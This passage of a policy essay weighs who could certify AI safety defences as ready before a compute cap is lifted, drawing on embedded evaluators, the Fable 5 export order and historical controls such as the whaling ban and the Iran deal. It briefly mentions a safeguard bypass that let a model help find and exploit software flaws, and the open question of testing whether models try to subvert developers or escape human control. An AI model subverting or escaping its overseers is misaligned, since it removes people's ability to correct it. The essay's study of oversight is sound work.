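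As late as 5 October, while these terms were being negotiated, Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators published, according to two people quoted in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions.

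Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets the standard that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR does well on financial independence, since it accepts no payment for risk assessments and raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. But it depends on Anthropic for access. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority at any time, and that METR is understaffed and has close social ties to the people it reviews. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the supervisors governments place inside large banks, but banks cannot dismiss those supervisors.

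Redactions are also a problem for anyone who would have to act on the findings. METR's November report, which came from a separate project that began well before the embedded arrangement, omits some of the evidence that most influenced its conclusions about risk. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the missing details could help others go faster. He may be right, but a foreign government that had to agree to raise a cap would still be relying on conclusions without seeing all the evidence behind them.

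OpenAI's version is weaker. In September Sam Altman promised evaluators employee-like access, and in November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research and two other groups. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. It may publish what staff tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, as Mowshowitz explains in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may interview, according to *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) in Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI. Apollo can at least report that OpenAI refused to confirm something, so readers can see where to be suspicious.

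### From evaluators to licensed auditors

None of these evaluators can stop a training run. A licensed auditor could, if the law required its approval for the run to go ahead.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six technology companies signed in September 2026, only partly provides for certifying readiness. Each company promises to hire an outside auditor or evaluator to check whether its controls and monitoring work as intended. The companies choose the auditors, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord sets no common testing method. An auditor could truthfully report that a company's controls worked as designed even if the design was too weak for the next model.

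State law is moving towards compulsory checks, with Illinois requiring audits of large AI developers from 2028. California's auditor registry addresses a simpler problem, which is that anybody can call themselves an AI auditor. A registry shows the public who is doing the audits, but the public has reason to trust those audits only if a licensing body tests auditors and can strike them off.

Who pays the auditor matters a great deal, and an experiment on pollution audits provides unusually good evidence of this. In Gujarat, India, factories used to choose and pay the firms that audited their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran an experiment in which the regulator randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a central fund and rechecked a sample of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the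 standard, and the factories then cut their pollution. A government could do the same with AI by paying evaluators from a levy on developers and assigning them at random, although it might have only four or five qualified groups to choose from.

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks for related protections. Evaluators should have no other significant business with the company, keep their funding if their findings are unflattering, and be able to speak directly to the board. Accenture, which owns another of Anthropic's evaluators, would struggle to meet the first condition because it also sells services built on Claude.

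Even a fully independent auditor needs specific claims to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of auditing is premature because researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. She would rather have companies publish their evidence, so that many researchers can argue about it and standards can develop. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) offers a more immediate remedy, in which the developer states specific safety claims and the evaluator tries to verify or refute each one. At OpenAI, one of the claims is that models have not tried to subvert their developers during internal use. An auditor can investigate that claim much more easily than the claim that a model is aligned, but lifting a cap would depend on something closer to the second claim.

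### National agencies and the Fable 5 order

A national agency can demand documents, enter buildings and fine people who lie to it, if a legislature gives it those powers. It can also use classified intelligence. Britain's AI Security Institute has shown that a government can hire people able to build tests as hard as any company's. Agencies are independent of the companies but less so of politicians. In June 2025, for example, the US Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave it a new emphasis on competitiveness, without a vote in Congress.

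The closest a government has come to lifting an AI restriction because safeguards improved was in June 2026. That restriction limited access to two finished models but did not limit compute, so Anthropic could still have started a larger training run.

1. Early that month, President Trump set up a voluntary scheme under which developers could show the government new models before release. Anthropic gave officials a preview of its new model and worked with them on the risks, according to a legal article on Mondaq.
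2. Anthropic then released Fable 5, a version of its powerful Mythos 5 with extra safeguards for public use.
3. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, it received an order to keep both models from all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, as Albergotti (2026), in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*, reported. It had 90 minutes to comply. Because it could not check users' nationality, it switched both models off for everybody.
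4. On 26 June, the government let a limited group of vetted users return to Mythos 5. On 30 June, 18 days after the order, it lifted the restrictions on both models.

A way around Fable 5's safeguards, found by Amazon researchers, triggered the order. It let the model identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic thought this too minor to justify the order, but it blocked the method and arranged for suspicious requests to go to a weaker model. It also promised to give the government earlier access to future models and to report malicious use, according to Republic World's *US Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic's Most Advanced AI Models*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to restore the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

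The Commerce Department does not appear to have published the test that Fable 5 passed, and in practice the test was whether officials were satisfied. They cannot have required safeguards that nobody could get around, because Anthropic said at the time that this was "probably impossible". An examiner could verify that the Amazon method was blocked, but that shows little about methods nobody had reported. The promises about later models may be useful, but they are not evidence that Fable 5 was safe.

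That makes it impossible to say whether the government erred, or in which direction. If the flaw was as minor as Anthropic claimed, the order was a false fail that cut off customers around the world for up to 18 days. One of them, the legal technology company Legion, sued over the harm to its Canadian teams. If the flaw was serious, the company and the officials who had previewed the model missed it before release. A written standard would have let outsiders tell which of these happened. But the government acted within days of the release and changed its mind within three weeks, and an agency that had to follow a long procedure could not have moved that fast.

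The Commerce Secretary sits in the president's cabinet, so the decision was also closer to one made by an elected government than by a technical agency. Elected politicians have the best claim to decide how much risk the public should bear, and voters can remove them. But they are the least able to judge a safety case, and an election or lobbying by a large employer can change their view when the evidence has not changed.

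### An international body and the Iran deal

If several countries cap training together, none is likely to accept a rival's word that it is safe to lift the cap. Finke's proposed organisation would judge readiness for all the signatories. Such a body could recruit widely and would not answer to any single government, but it would have only the information its members let it see. Members can also ignore their own experts, as the whaling scientists' dispute showed.

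The 2015 nuclear agreement between Iran and six world powers is a good guide to how this might work, because it combined fixed dates, an early exit based on inspectors' findings and a means of restoring sanctions. Iran accepted limits on enriching uranium, and the other countries lifted many of their sanctions in January 2016, after the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) confirmed that Iran had taken the agreed first steps.

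The restrictions on Iran were to end in stages. The United Nations arms embargo was to end after five years and the UN missile restrictions after eight. The main limits on centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, were to last ten years, and the limits on the purity and quantity of enriched uranium were to last fifteen.

The Iran nuclear deal allowed the arms embargo, the missile restrictions and some remaining sanctions to end early, but not the enrichment limits. The condition was that the IAEA reach its "broader conclusion", a finding that all nuclear material in a country is in peaceful use. To reach it, inspectors must find no sign of diverted material or hidden nuclear activity anywhere in the country. That had taken about four years in Japan and about a decade in Turkey. The IAEA never reached this conclusion for Iran, so none of the measures ended early. The embargo expired on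 schedule in October 2020 and the missile restrictions in October 2023, by which time Iran had been breaking the enrichment limits for four years. The European Union and Britain kept their own sanctions in place.

The Iran nuclear deal included a rule for re-imposing sanctions, known as snapback. Normally, any of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can veto new sanctions. Under the deal, a participant could complain of serious non-compliance, and the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so neither Russia nor China could use its own veto to stop the sanctions from returning.

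The United States left the deal in 2018, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. Iran began to exceed them in 2019 and was enriching uranium to 60%, close to weapons grade, by April 2021. When the United States tried to use snapback in 2020, 13 of the Council's 15 members rejected the attempt because the country had left the deal. Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback in August 2025. In September a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted received only four votes, and the sanctions returned about three weeks before the power to restore them would have expired. Russia and China refused to recognise the restored sanctions.

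Snapback restored the sanctions but not the situation of 2016. By June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, and the IAEA could not verify afterwards where that uranium was. The inspectors had accurately reported Iran's compliance and then its breaches, but governments acted on those reports only when it suited them. A certifier for AI compute would need its findings to have some automatic effect, because governments could otherwise ignore accurate findings for years.

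| Certifier | Expertise | Access | Independence | Who can remove it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Highest | Complete | None | Its own board |
| Licensed auditor | High, but few qualified groups | What a contract or law grants | Depends on who chooses and pays | The client or the licensing body |
| National agency | Varies with budget and pay | Can be compulsory | From companies more than politicians | Ministers, the president or the legislature |
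| Elected government | Low without advisers | Through its agencies | Open to lobbying | Voters |
| International body | High if members lend staff | Where countries consent | From any single country | Member countries, or a host that expels inspectors |

### How sure is sure enough

Even if everyone trusts the certifier and it reports a 90% chance that defences are ready, whether to lift the cap still depends on how the harm from lifting it too early compares with the harm from keeping it too long.

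Let *L* be the loss if governments lift the cap too early, and *C* the loss if they hold it for one more review period when defences are already ready. If the probability of readiness is *p*, the expected loss from lifting is (1 − *p*)*L* and the expected loss from holding is *pC*. Lifting is better when

(1 − *p*)*L* < *pC*, or *p* > *L* / (*L* + *C*).

Someone who thinks lifting too early is 99 times as bad as waiting one more period (*L* = 99*C*) should demand 99% confidence that the defences are ready. Someone who thinks it is four times as bad (*L* = 4*C*) should demand 80%. If both are 90% confident, the first expects a loss of 9.9*C* from lifting and 0.9*C* from holding, and votes to hold. The second expects a loss of 0.4*C* from lifting and 0.9*C* from holding, and votes to lift. They agree on every fact about the defences, so another safety study that left the estimate at 90% would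 not resolve their disagreement.

The rule assumes that the next review will settle the matter. If nobody expects to learn anything, waiting only postpones the same risk. If the estimate stays at 90%, even the more cautious person would expect to lose as much by keeping the cap for 11 periods (11 × 0.9*C* = 9.9*C*) as by lifting it now. A very cautious government therefore has good reason to fund research that would change the estimate. Without it, the government would eventually conclude, by its own reasoning, that it should lift a cap it considers unsafe to lift.

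The same arithmetic shows how much a certifier's independence matters. Suppose defences have an even chance of being ready before the test, and a careful certifier passes 90% of ready defences and 10% of unready ones. A pass then raises the chance of readiness to 90%. If the certifier is so eager to please that it passes half of unready defences, a pass raises the chance to only 64%, which is too low for either person. Independent passes from two careful certifiers would raise it to 98.8%, and from three to 99.9%. But if three auditors all work from the same redacted company data, their passes provide little more evidence than one, because the same gaps in the data can mislead all three.

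Scientists or auditors should therefore estimate *p*, and elected governments should decide how high it must be, because no experiment can determine how to weigh delayed medicines against a catastrophe. Governments should set this threshold before they see the estimate, since otherwise they could set it low enough for any estimate to pass.

### Who wins when nobody decides

Certifiers will sometimes deadlock, and then the default rule determines whether the cap stays. If the cap lapses by default, as under Finke's plan, its supporters have to persuade everyone to extend it. If it continues by default, they only have to prevent an agreement to lift it.

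Vetoes make the default much more likely to prevail. Suppose five governments must all approve a change, and each independently has a 90% chance of doing so. The chance that all five approve is only 0.9^5, or 59%. A cap that continues by default therefore has a 41% chance of staying even though each government was likely to want it lifted, and a cap that lapses without unanimous renewal has the same chance of ending even though each was likely to want it kept. Snapback's designers understood this and reversed the effect of the veto, so that deadlock would bring the sanctions back.

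The burden of proof has a similar effect inside one country. During the Fable 5 order, Anthropic had to satisfy officials before it could restore access. A draft bill that leaked from Anthropic would put much more of the burden on the government. Nathan Calvin, a critic of the bill, thinks it would set an "enormously high bar" for officials who wanted to block a model, as Mowshowitz recounts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. When the evidence is as thin as it is for alignment, the side that has to prove its case will usually lose. Someone for whom *L* is 99 times *C* should therefore want developers to prove that larger models are safe. Someone who puts the ratio below one, because they think the danger is small and the delay expensive, should want the government to prove them unsafe.

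### Putting a control back

A mistaken decision to lift a cap does less damage if governments can reverse it. Suppose *L* is 99 times *C*, but re-imposing the cap would prevent nine-tenths of the harm. The remaining loss is 9.9*C*, so the confidence needed to lift the cap falls from 99% to about 91%. This could reduce much of the disagreement between cautious and less cautious governments if they believed the cap would be re-imposed when needed.

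The Fable 5 order was easy to enforce because the model ran on computers that Anthropic controlled. If Anthropic had published the model's weights, the learned numbers needed to run it, an order to switch it off would have failed because other people would already have had copies. If governments lifted a compute cap for a single month, that could lead to a published model that people use for years, including to train other models. Re-imposing the cap would prevent another large training run but would not stop people from using the published model.

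Chips are only slightly easier to recover than files. Officials can cancel an export licence before a shipment leaves, but after delivery they have to find the chips and persuade or compel the owner to stop using them. If the owner is in another country, that requires the other government's help. Chips that need regular permission to run would make this simpler, but no working prototype exists. A company that has borrowed billions to build a data centre for larger models, and the bank that lent the money, will also fight a renewed cap much harder than they fought the original one.

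Governments could keep each increase reversible by attaching conditions to it. Developers could train a larger model, but until the next review they would have to keep its weights in approved data centres and could not publish them or send copies abroad. Owners of new chips would register them before the cap rose. The law would state in advance which findings bring the old cap back, and a deadlocked vote would also restore it, as under the "snapback" rule for UN sanctions on Iran. These conditions would burden developers, and limits on open publication would hurt researchers who cannot afford to train models themselves. The conditions would also need to stay in force until the danger had passed. The power to restore sanctions on Iran was due to expire on 18 October 2025, whether or not Iran was keeping to its limits.

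## Past controls that were to end when a technology was ready

The nine treaties that Finke examined contain no readiness tests, but governments have occasionally written something close to one into other controls. Four of these controls are old enough to have known results: a ban on commercial whaling, a bar on new nuclear plants in California, the limit on liquids in hand luggage, and US licensing of powerful computers for export.

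### Commercial whaling since 1982

In 1982 the International Whaling Commission (IWC), through which governments regulate whale hunting, voted to set all commercial catch limits at zero from the 1985/86 season. *The 'moratorium'*, a history on the IWC's older website, gives two main reasons. Scientists knew too little about whale numbers for members to agree on safe catches, and members disagreed about whether whaling was acceptable at all.

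The exit clause covered only the first reason. It committed members to review the ban using "the best scientific advice", and to assess its effects on whale stocks and consider other catch limits by 1990, according to the text that the California Coastal Commission (2010) reproduces. It did not require them to adopt new limits. The zero limits applied to 1986 "and thereafter", so the ban continues unless members change it, which takes three-quarters of the votes cast.

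The IWC's Scientific Committee spent more than eight years developing a safe way to set catch limits. Its Revised Management Procedure calculates them from estimates of whale numbers and records of past catches, and the scientists used computer simulations to check that it would still protect whales if those data were wrong. The IWC accepted a draft in 1992, and the Los Angeles Times' *World Ban on Whaling to Continue* (1992) reported that whaling seemed closer. But members declined to adopt the finished procedure in 1993, and the committee's chair, Philip Hammond, resigned in protest.

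A year later, the International Whaling Commission's *Resolution on the Revised Management Scheme* (1994) accepted the procedure as completing "the main scientific component" of a wider management scheme. It ruled out using the procedure until members had agreed on the rest of the scheme, including inspectors and observers. Members had good reason to wait, because they had just learned that the Soviet Union had under-reported its catches for years, including large numbers of blue, humpback and right whales, and a safe catch limit does not protect whales if ships ignore it.

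Members then negotiated over inspection for twelve years. They disagreed about how many observers to send, how to track ships, how to use DNA records to detect illegal whale meat, and who would pay. In 2004 the IWC's chair, Henrik Fischer, proposed a compromise that would end the ban on a set date but confine whaling to national waters for about the first five years. Some governments thought his safeguards were too weak. Others objected to any link between finishing the management scheme and lifting the ban, which suggests that no inspection scheme would have won their votes.

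In 2005 Japan proposed a scheme that would have lifted the ban. It needed 39 of the 52 votes cast but received 23. *Another close call* reports that a year later members voted 33 to 32 to declare the ban "no longer necessary", but lifting it would have taken 49 of those 65 votes. By then the IWC's working group had confirmed that the talks were at an impasse.

Supporters of the ban have since adopted a more demanding aim. In 2018 members of the International Whaling Commission (IWC) voted 40 to 27, with four abstentions, for a declaration that reaffirmed the ban, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Highlights and images for 13 September 2018* (2018). The declaration, the IWC's *Resolução CIB Florianópolis -SC* (2018), makes the commission responsible for restoring whale populations to their pre-industrial levels. A population can support some hunting long before it recovers that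 far. Other objections don't depend on whale numbers. In October 2026 a British minister called commercial whaling "unnecessarily cruel", in Defra's *80th anniversary of International Whaling Commission*.

The ban is still in place. At the IWC meeting that ended on 2 October 2026, opponents of the ban withdrew a resolution that would have opened a path back to commercial whaling, according to Mongabay's *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling* (2026). But Norway, which objects to the ban, and Iceland, which has a reservation to it, can still hunt legally, according to NOAA Fisheries' *International Whaling Commission*. Japan left the IWC in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters, Digital Journal reports. Iceland's government now plans a bill that could end whaling there permanently, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *«Bittere Bilanz» in Hobart*.

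The scientists finished their part, but the inspection scheme that members had also required never existed, so politicians were not simply ignoring the scientists' work. Still, the dispute over linking the scheme to the ban shows that many governments wanted to keep the ban for reasons the 1982 text did not mention.

A training cap could run into the same problem. Suppose some governments vote for a cap because they fear misaligned AI and others because they fear mass unemployment, but the treaty mentions only alignment. If researchers solve alignment, the second group will still want the cap, and under the IWC's voting rule they could keep it with just over a quarter of the votes. Governments that wanted the cap lifted might then leave, as Japan did. A country that left a compute agreement could train a model that endangers everybody, whereas Japan's departure mainly affects the whales it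 hunts.

### New nuclear plants in California

California's nuclear law has a clearer exit condition than the whaling ban, and it names a certifier. In 1976 the state barred new nuclear power plants until somebody had shown how to dispose of high-level waste, most of which is spent fuel that stays dangerous for many thousands of years. The law exempted plants at two existing sites, Diablo Canyon and San Onofre.

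LegalFix's *Section 25524.2* reproduces the conditions.

1. The California Energy Commission must find that a demonstrated means of disposal exists and that the responsible US agency has approved it.
2. The commission must report this finding to the state Legislature, where either house can reject it within 100 legislative days.

The law does not require a disposal site to be open. Under a companion section on plants whose fuel needs reprocessing, the Energy Commission continues to process applications in the meantime but may not grant a certificate, and nobody may start building the permanent structures, according to FindLaw's *California Code, Public Resources Code*. If nobody makes the finding, these restrictions stay in place.

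The Energy Commission concluded in 1978 that the disposal condition had not been met, and it has never found otherwise. In 1982, Congress made the federal government responsible for high-level waste and told it to start collecting the waste by 1998. In 1987, Congress narrowed the search for a site to Yucca Mountain in Nevada. The US Energy Department applied for a licence to build there in 2008, but the Obama administration abandoned the project in 2010 after long opposition from Nevada. The country still has no permanent site. The California Energy Commission's *Nuclear Power Reactors in California* (2020) describes the bar as lasting until the federal government implements a solution.

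California could do little to meet its own condition, because the decision was up to the federal government and the most likely repository site was in another state. Finland has built a repository for used fuel deep in its bedrock, which is good evidence that the engineering is possible, but California's law still requires approval by a US agency.

Some people may have preferred that the test remain unmet. Legislators passed the 1976 measures as an alternative to a ballot initiative that would have restricted nuclear power more severely, which voters then rejected. In 2011 campaigners proposed extending the disposal test to existing plants, which would have had to stop generating until the federal government approved a disposal technology. The proposal did not become law, but it shows how a test that nobody expects to be met soon can serve as a ban.

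The condition had a reasonable purpose. The US Supreme Court upheld the law in 1983 because it accepted that California's concern was economic, since a plant with nowhere to send its used fuel might have to close early or become very expensive to run. It is unclear how many plants the law prevented, because American utilities ordered almost no new reactors for about thirty years after 1978, even in states with no such rule.

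The California Legislature can repeal the bar like any other state law, even if there is still no disposal method. *Ensuring Power Reliability in California*, a paper from the free-market research group Independent Institute, argued for repeal in April 2026, when the bar was still in force.

A compute cap that ended only once every country had joined a global AI project would depend on others in the same way, but the harm from waiting would probably differ. A state that cannot build a reactor can build gas plants or solar farms instead, while a country under a training cap may have no substitute for a more capable model. A fixed training cap also weakens as algorithms improve, whereas a ban on reactors is just as strict after fifty years.

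### Liquids in hand luggage

In August 2006, British police stopped a plot to blow up transatlantic flights with liquid explosives disguised as soft drinks. Governments then limited liquids to 100 millilitres per container, because airport X-ray machines could not reliably tell an explosive from a harmless liquid. They expected to relax the limit once better scanners arrived. The new machines use computed tomography (CT), the same technique used in hospitals, to build a three-dimensional model of the bag (Scientific American, *Heathrow dropped its 100-ml liquids rule. This scanner tech made it possible*).

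Governments repeatedly missed the dates they set for the change. EU rules once called for an end to the restrictions by April 2013, but the equipment was not ready. Britain told its major airports to install the new scanners by December 2022, then moved the deadline to June 2024. The British limit was due to expire that month, but it stayed because many airports still lacked the scanners, according to NBAA (2024), an American business aviation association.

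The EU's experience in 2024 is more useful for designing a readiness test. Some European airports with approved CT scanners had stopped enforcing the 100-millilitre limit on liquids. On 1 September 2024 the EU reimposed the limit at those airports because of technical problems with the scanners. TravelMole's *EU reversal of 100ml liquid limit at airport’s security screening generates confusion* (2025) reports that in late July 2025 the EU again allowed containers of up to two litres at airports with approved equipment. The scanners had passed a new round of certification after "performance concerns", according to International Airport Review's *ACI EUROPE urges EU to reform airport security equipment certification*.

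The certifier had approved a technology, lost confidence in it, restored the control, and lifted it again about eleven months later. Officials gave the public few details of the fault, so it is hard to say whether the first approval was a false pass or the reversal was overcautious. Restoring the limit worked in either case, because security staff could go back to enforcing it and a passenger who had carried a litre of liquid in July posed no continuing danger in September. Restoring a compute cap, by contrast, would not remove models trained while it was lifted.

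Even an approved scanner changes nothing at an airport that hasn't bought one. EU airports do not have to install the machines, which cost much more than older X-ray scanners, Travel Tomorrow notes. The results in 2026 are uneven:

- Heathrow, Edinburgh and Birmingham allow containers of up to two litres, according to Baker, in *The UK’s airport liquid rules for 2026*.
- At Stansted, Luton and London City, passengers could leave liquids in their bags in February 2026 but were still limited to 100 millilitres, according to Euro Weekly News' *Goodbye 100ml rule?* (2026).
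- At Munich, the limit that month depended on which security lane a passenger used.

Britain's baseline limit for liquids in hand luggage was still 100 millilitres on 1 October 2026, according to Counter-IED Report's *EU to reintroduce 100ml liquid rule with ‘significant’ disruption for passengers*. Installing new scanners doesn't guarantee that the limit will change. When National Geographic compared countries, many American airports had CT scanners but still limited containers to 3.4 ounces, or about 100 millilitres.

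Lifting the liquids limit airport by airport makes sense because a scanner at Edinburgh protects flights from Edinburgh, whatever equipment Luton has. Governments can't safely loosen a training cap one country at a time. If Britain's hospitals were secure and its government allowed a larger training run, the resulting model could be stolen and used against hospitals in Brazil. The airport approach would better suit access to a finished model, since a developer could give access first to organisations that had passed a security test.

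### Exports of powerful computers

The fourth case was an early compute control. The United States required a licence to export powerful computers to countries such as China, India and Russia, because such machines help to design nuclear weapons and break codes. The limit was measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), and presidents raised it as computers improved. The change announced in January 2002 was the seventh since 1993, according to *Export Controls* (2002), a report by the US congressional audit agency now called the Government Accountability Office. The limit had increased nearly a thousandfold in eight years, doubling an average of about once every ten months.

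The last increases came quickly. One announced in August 2000 raised the limit for China's group of countries to 28,000 MTOPS, according to the Commerce Department's *High Performance Computers* (2002). In January 2002, President Bush announced an increase from 85,000 to 190,000.

The law set no condition for ending these controls altogether, but it did set a test for loosening them. Under a 1998 act, the president had to send Congress a report that covered three subjects:

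- how far foreign suppliers already sold computers between the old limit and the new one;
- every significant military use of such computers;
- the effect of those uses on US national security.

The president decided whether to change the limit and also wrote the justification. GAO reviewed the reasoning but could not block the decision. If the president did nothing, the old limit stayed in place.

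GAO found that the report for the 2002 increase failed on all three subjects. The administration had predicted that ten companies would soon be selling servers with 32 Intel Itanium processors, powerful enough to approach the new limit. GAO asked the companies in May 2002 and found that only Unisys made such a machine. The others planned to start in 2003 or later, or had no plans to.

The computer industry made the prediction, and a letter from an industry coalition had prompted the review. Commerce officials told GAO that they had not studied foreign availability because the industry had made its case informally. The old limit was also blocking few sales. In 2001 exporters applied for 16 licences for computers at or above it, and the government approved 15.

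The report contained little on military uses, and Defense Department officials said the government had based the new limit on the market and on what it thought it could control. Yet machines at or below 190,000 MTOPS could meet 98% of the department's own computing needs. A US Energy Department report had concluded that computers of only 10,000 MTOPS would be of significant use to China's nuclear weapons designers. The US government also had trouble checking how buyers used the machines. It had more than 700 inspections outstanding in China, partly because the Chinese government controlled the schedule.

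The State Department conceded gaps in the justification but defended the decision, arguing that the controls no longer worked because countries could link many smaller computers together. GAO cited an October 2001 Defense Department analysis, which found that such clusters did not match a single powerful machine. GAO was probably right about 2002, but the State Department was probably right about the longer run. Most of the world's leading supercomputers are now clusters, and a single H100 chip can perform about 5,000 times as many operations per second as the 2002 limit allowed, although the two measures are not strictly comparable. The limit could not have stayed at 190,000 MTOPS for long, but the government raised it to that level before the evidence supported doing so.

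GAO reported that government and industry officials no longer considered MTOPS a valid way to compare computers, and the United States replaced it with another measure in 2006. The controls continued under the new measure, and in October 2022 the US government added strict limits on exports of advanced AI chips to China.

The government made these increases mainly because it expected buyers to be able to get equivalent machines elsewhere. Nobody had shown that the danger had gone, either because China's weapons designers had less use for fast computers or because the United States had a defence against what they might design. Foreign availability is a reasonable ground for ending an export control, since a licence rule does little good if a Japanese or French company will sell the buyer the same computer, but it is a much weaker ground for lifting a training cap that covers all the main producers.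 If a country outside the agreement could train equally capable models, however, or if better algorithms let developers reach the same capability below the cap, supporters of lifting the cap would have the same argument, and the same commercial reasons to make it too early.

### What separates the four cases

These four cases are well-documented controls whose exit or loosening depended on technology. They are not a representative sample of all temporary controls, partly because controls that ended on time tend to attract less attention afterwards. They can show how an exit condition fails, but not how often exit conditions fail.

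| Control | Condition for ending or loosening it | Who decides | If nobody decides | Position in 2026 | What mattered most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whaling ban | Scientific assessment by 1990, then possible new catch limits | IWC members, by three-quarters of votes | Ban stays | In force in October, though three countries hunt commercially | Many members opposed whaling whatever the science |
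| California's bar on new nuclear plants | Demonstrated and federally approved waste disposal | State Energy Commission, subject to the Legislature | Bar stays | In force in April | Federal government had to act first |
| Airport liquids limit | Scanners that can detect liquid explosives | Regulators approve scanners and airports buy them | Limit stays | Lifted at some airports and lanes | Airports bought scanners at different times |
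| US computer export limits | Report on foreign supply, military uses and security | The president | Old limit stays | Replaced by other measures | Expected foreign supply and industry pressure |

Decision rules probably mattered more than the quality of the evidence in determining which controls loosened. Whaling scientists spent eight years on their procedure and tested it against bad data, but lifting the ban required three-quarters of the votes cast, and it stayed in place. A US president could raise the computer export limit alone, and it more than doubled even though the government relied on an industry forecast that was wrong about nine companies out of ten. A compute treaty that needed near-unanimous consent to raise its cap would be closer to the whaling ban, however good its readiness tests, while a national cap that one official could raise would be closer to the export limits.

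The whaling ban's drafters could have avoided some of the later dispute by stating every reason for the ban and giving each its own exit condition. A government that opposed whaling as cruel would then have had to propose a permanent ban openly and win the votes for it. Under a compute treaty written this way, a government that wanted to limit AI mainly to protect jobs would have to do the same. Stating every reason might make the treaty harder to agree on, since vague wording lets governments with different aims sign the same text. But a government that thinks it is accepting a temporary cap should know before it signs whether the others also see the cap as temporary.

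California's problem calls for a different remedy, which is a fallback in the law. For example, if no federal agency had approved a disposal method after fifteen years, the state commission could have judged the technology on its own evidence, including evidence from abroad. A compute cap that depended on a global project or an international agency could include a similar fallback. The fallback would need a strict standard of evidence. Otherwise, a government that wanted to end the cap could delay the agency until the fallback applied.

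A simple change would have been to require airports to install scanners, with public money for smaller airports. Governments could do the same for the hospitals and water companies whose security had to improve before a training cap could end.

GAO suggested that Congress consider requiring the full legal assessment before any further change to the computer export limit. A law on training caps could go further and make an increase invalid until an independent body had checked the claim used to justify it. If a company argued that foreign developers already had equally capable models, examiners could test those models before the cap rose. GAO's check of the ten server makers took only a few months, but it came after the president had announced the increase.

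## Why some temporary controls persist and others end early

California's bar on new nuclear reactors has lasted fifty years, while some restraints on AI have lasted only weeks. A temporary training cap could fail by ending before defences are ready or by staying in place once they are.

### Why a control might stay

The best-known explanation is the *ratchet effect*, which the economist Robert Higgs described in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987). Government takes on new powers in a war or a depression, and afterwards gives up many of them but keeps more than it would have had without the crisis. Higgs thought this happens largely because people who have lived under a new power come to see it as normal. He also thought that governments in a crisis often prefer orders to spending, since taxpayers notice a tax but cannot easily add up what an order costs them. If he is right, a control will loosen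 once the danger passes, but part of it will remain. New York City's rent controls, for example, date from the Second World War, according to Econlib's *Government Growth*. A cap on AI training might similarly leave behind chip registers and inspectors.

The evidence for a general ratchet is mixed. Econlib's *Government Spending* objects that the theory explains neither the long period of stable US government spending before 1929 nor the steady growth since 1953. Federal employment rose from 1.9 million in 1950 to 3 million in 2024, according to the Independent Institute, but the population more than doubled, so there are now fewer federal employees per person. Higgs could reply that he was interested in the extent of government control, which employee counts don't measure.

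Some controls last because some people benefit from them. Sitting tenants gain from rent control, and companies that already hold a licence gain when regulators stop issuing new licences. On this view, controls are likely to last longest where a small, organised group gains a lot and everyone else loses a little.

Officials are also more likely to be blamed for lifting a control too early than for keeping it too long. Voters know who was responsible if a regulator lifts a cap and a catastrophe follows, but patients may never find out that a cap delayed a drug they needed by three years. Officials are therefore unlikely to end a control on their own initiative unless the people it harms can see what they are losing.

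A control can acquire new purposes too. An agency that has a power will find other problems it could help with, and then meeting the original exit condition is no longer enough to end the control. Another possible explanation is routine. Renewing a control takes only a signature, while ending one means reopening arrangements that people are used to. If routine is the main reason controls persist, we would expect officials to renew them in batches, with little explanation, until something makes renewal difficult.

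### American emergencies, renewed a year at a time

In 1973 a Senate committee found four outdated US national emergencies still in effect, including one from the 1933 bank crisis, according to Little's history of emergency powers for History.com. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976. Under that law, a declaration lapses after a year by default, according to The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting*, but the president can renew it.

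Fifty years later, at least 47 emergencies are in force, not counting several whose status is unclear. The count comes from the Brennan Center for Justice's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act*, which lists all 91 declarations up to June 2026. The oldest still in force froze Iranian government property in November 1979. The table covers declarations made at least ten years ago.

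| Years of declaration | Declarations | Lasted at least ten years | Still in force in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1979–1999 | 28 | 11 | 6 |
| 2000–2009 | 17 | 14 | 9 |
| 2010–2015 | 11 | 9 | 9 |

Altogether, 34 of these 56 emergencies lasted ten years or more, about the number expected if each had a 95% chance of renewal every year. Eight of the early declarations covered export rules or weapons controls that another law or declaration then took over. Without them, the first row would be 11 of 20, and the increase after 1999 would be smaller.

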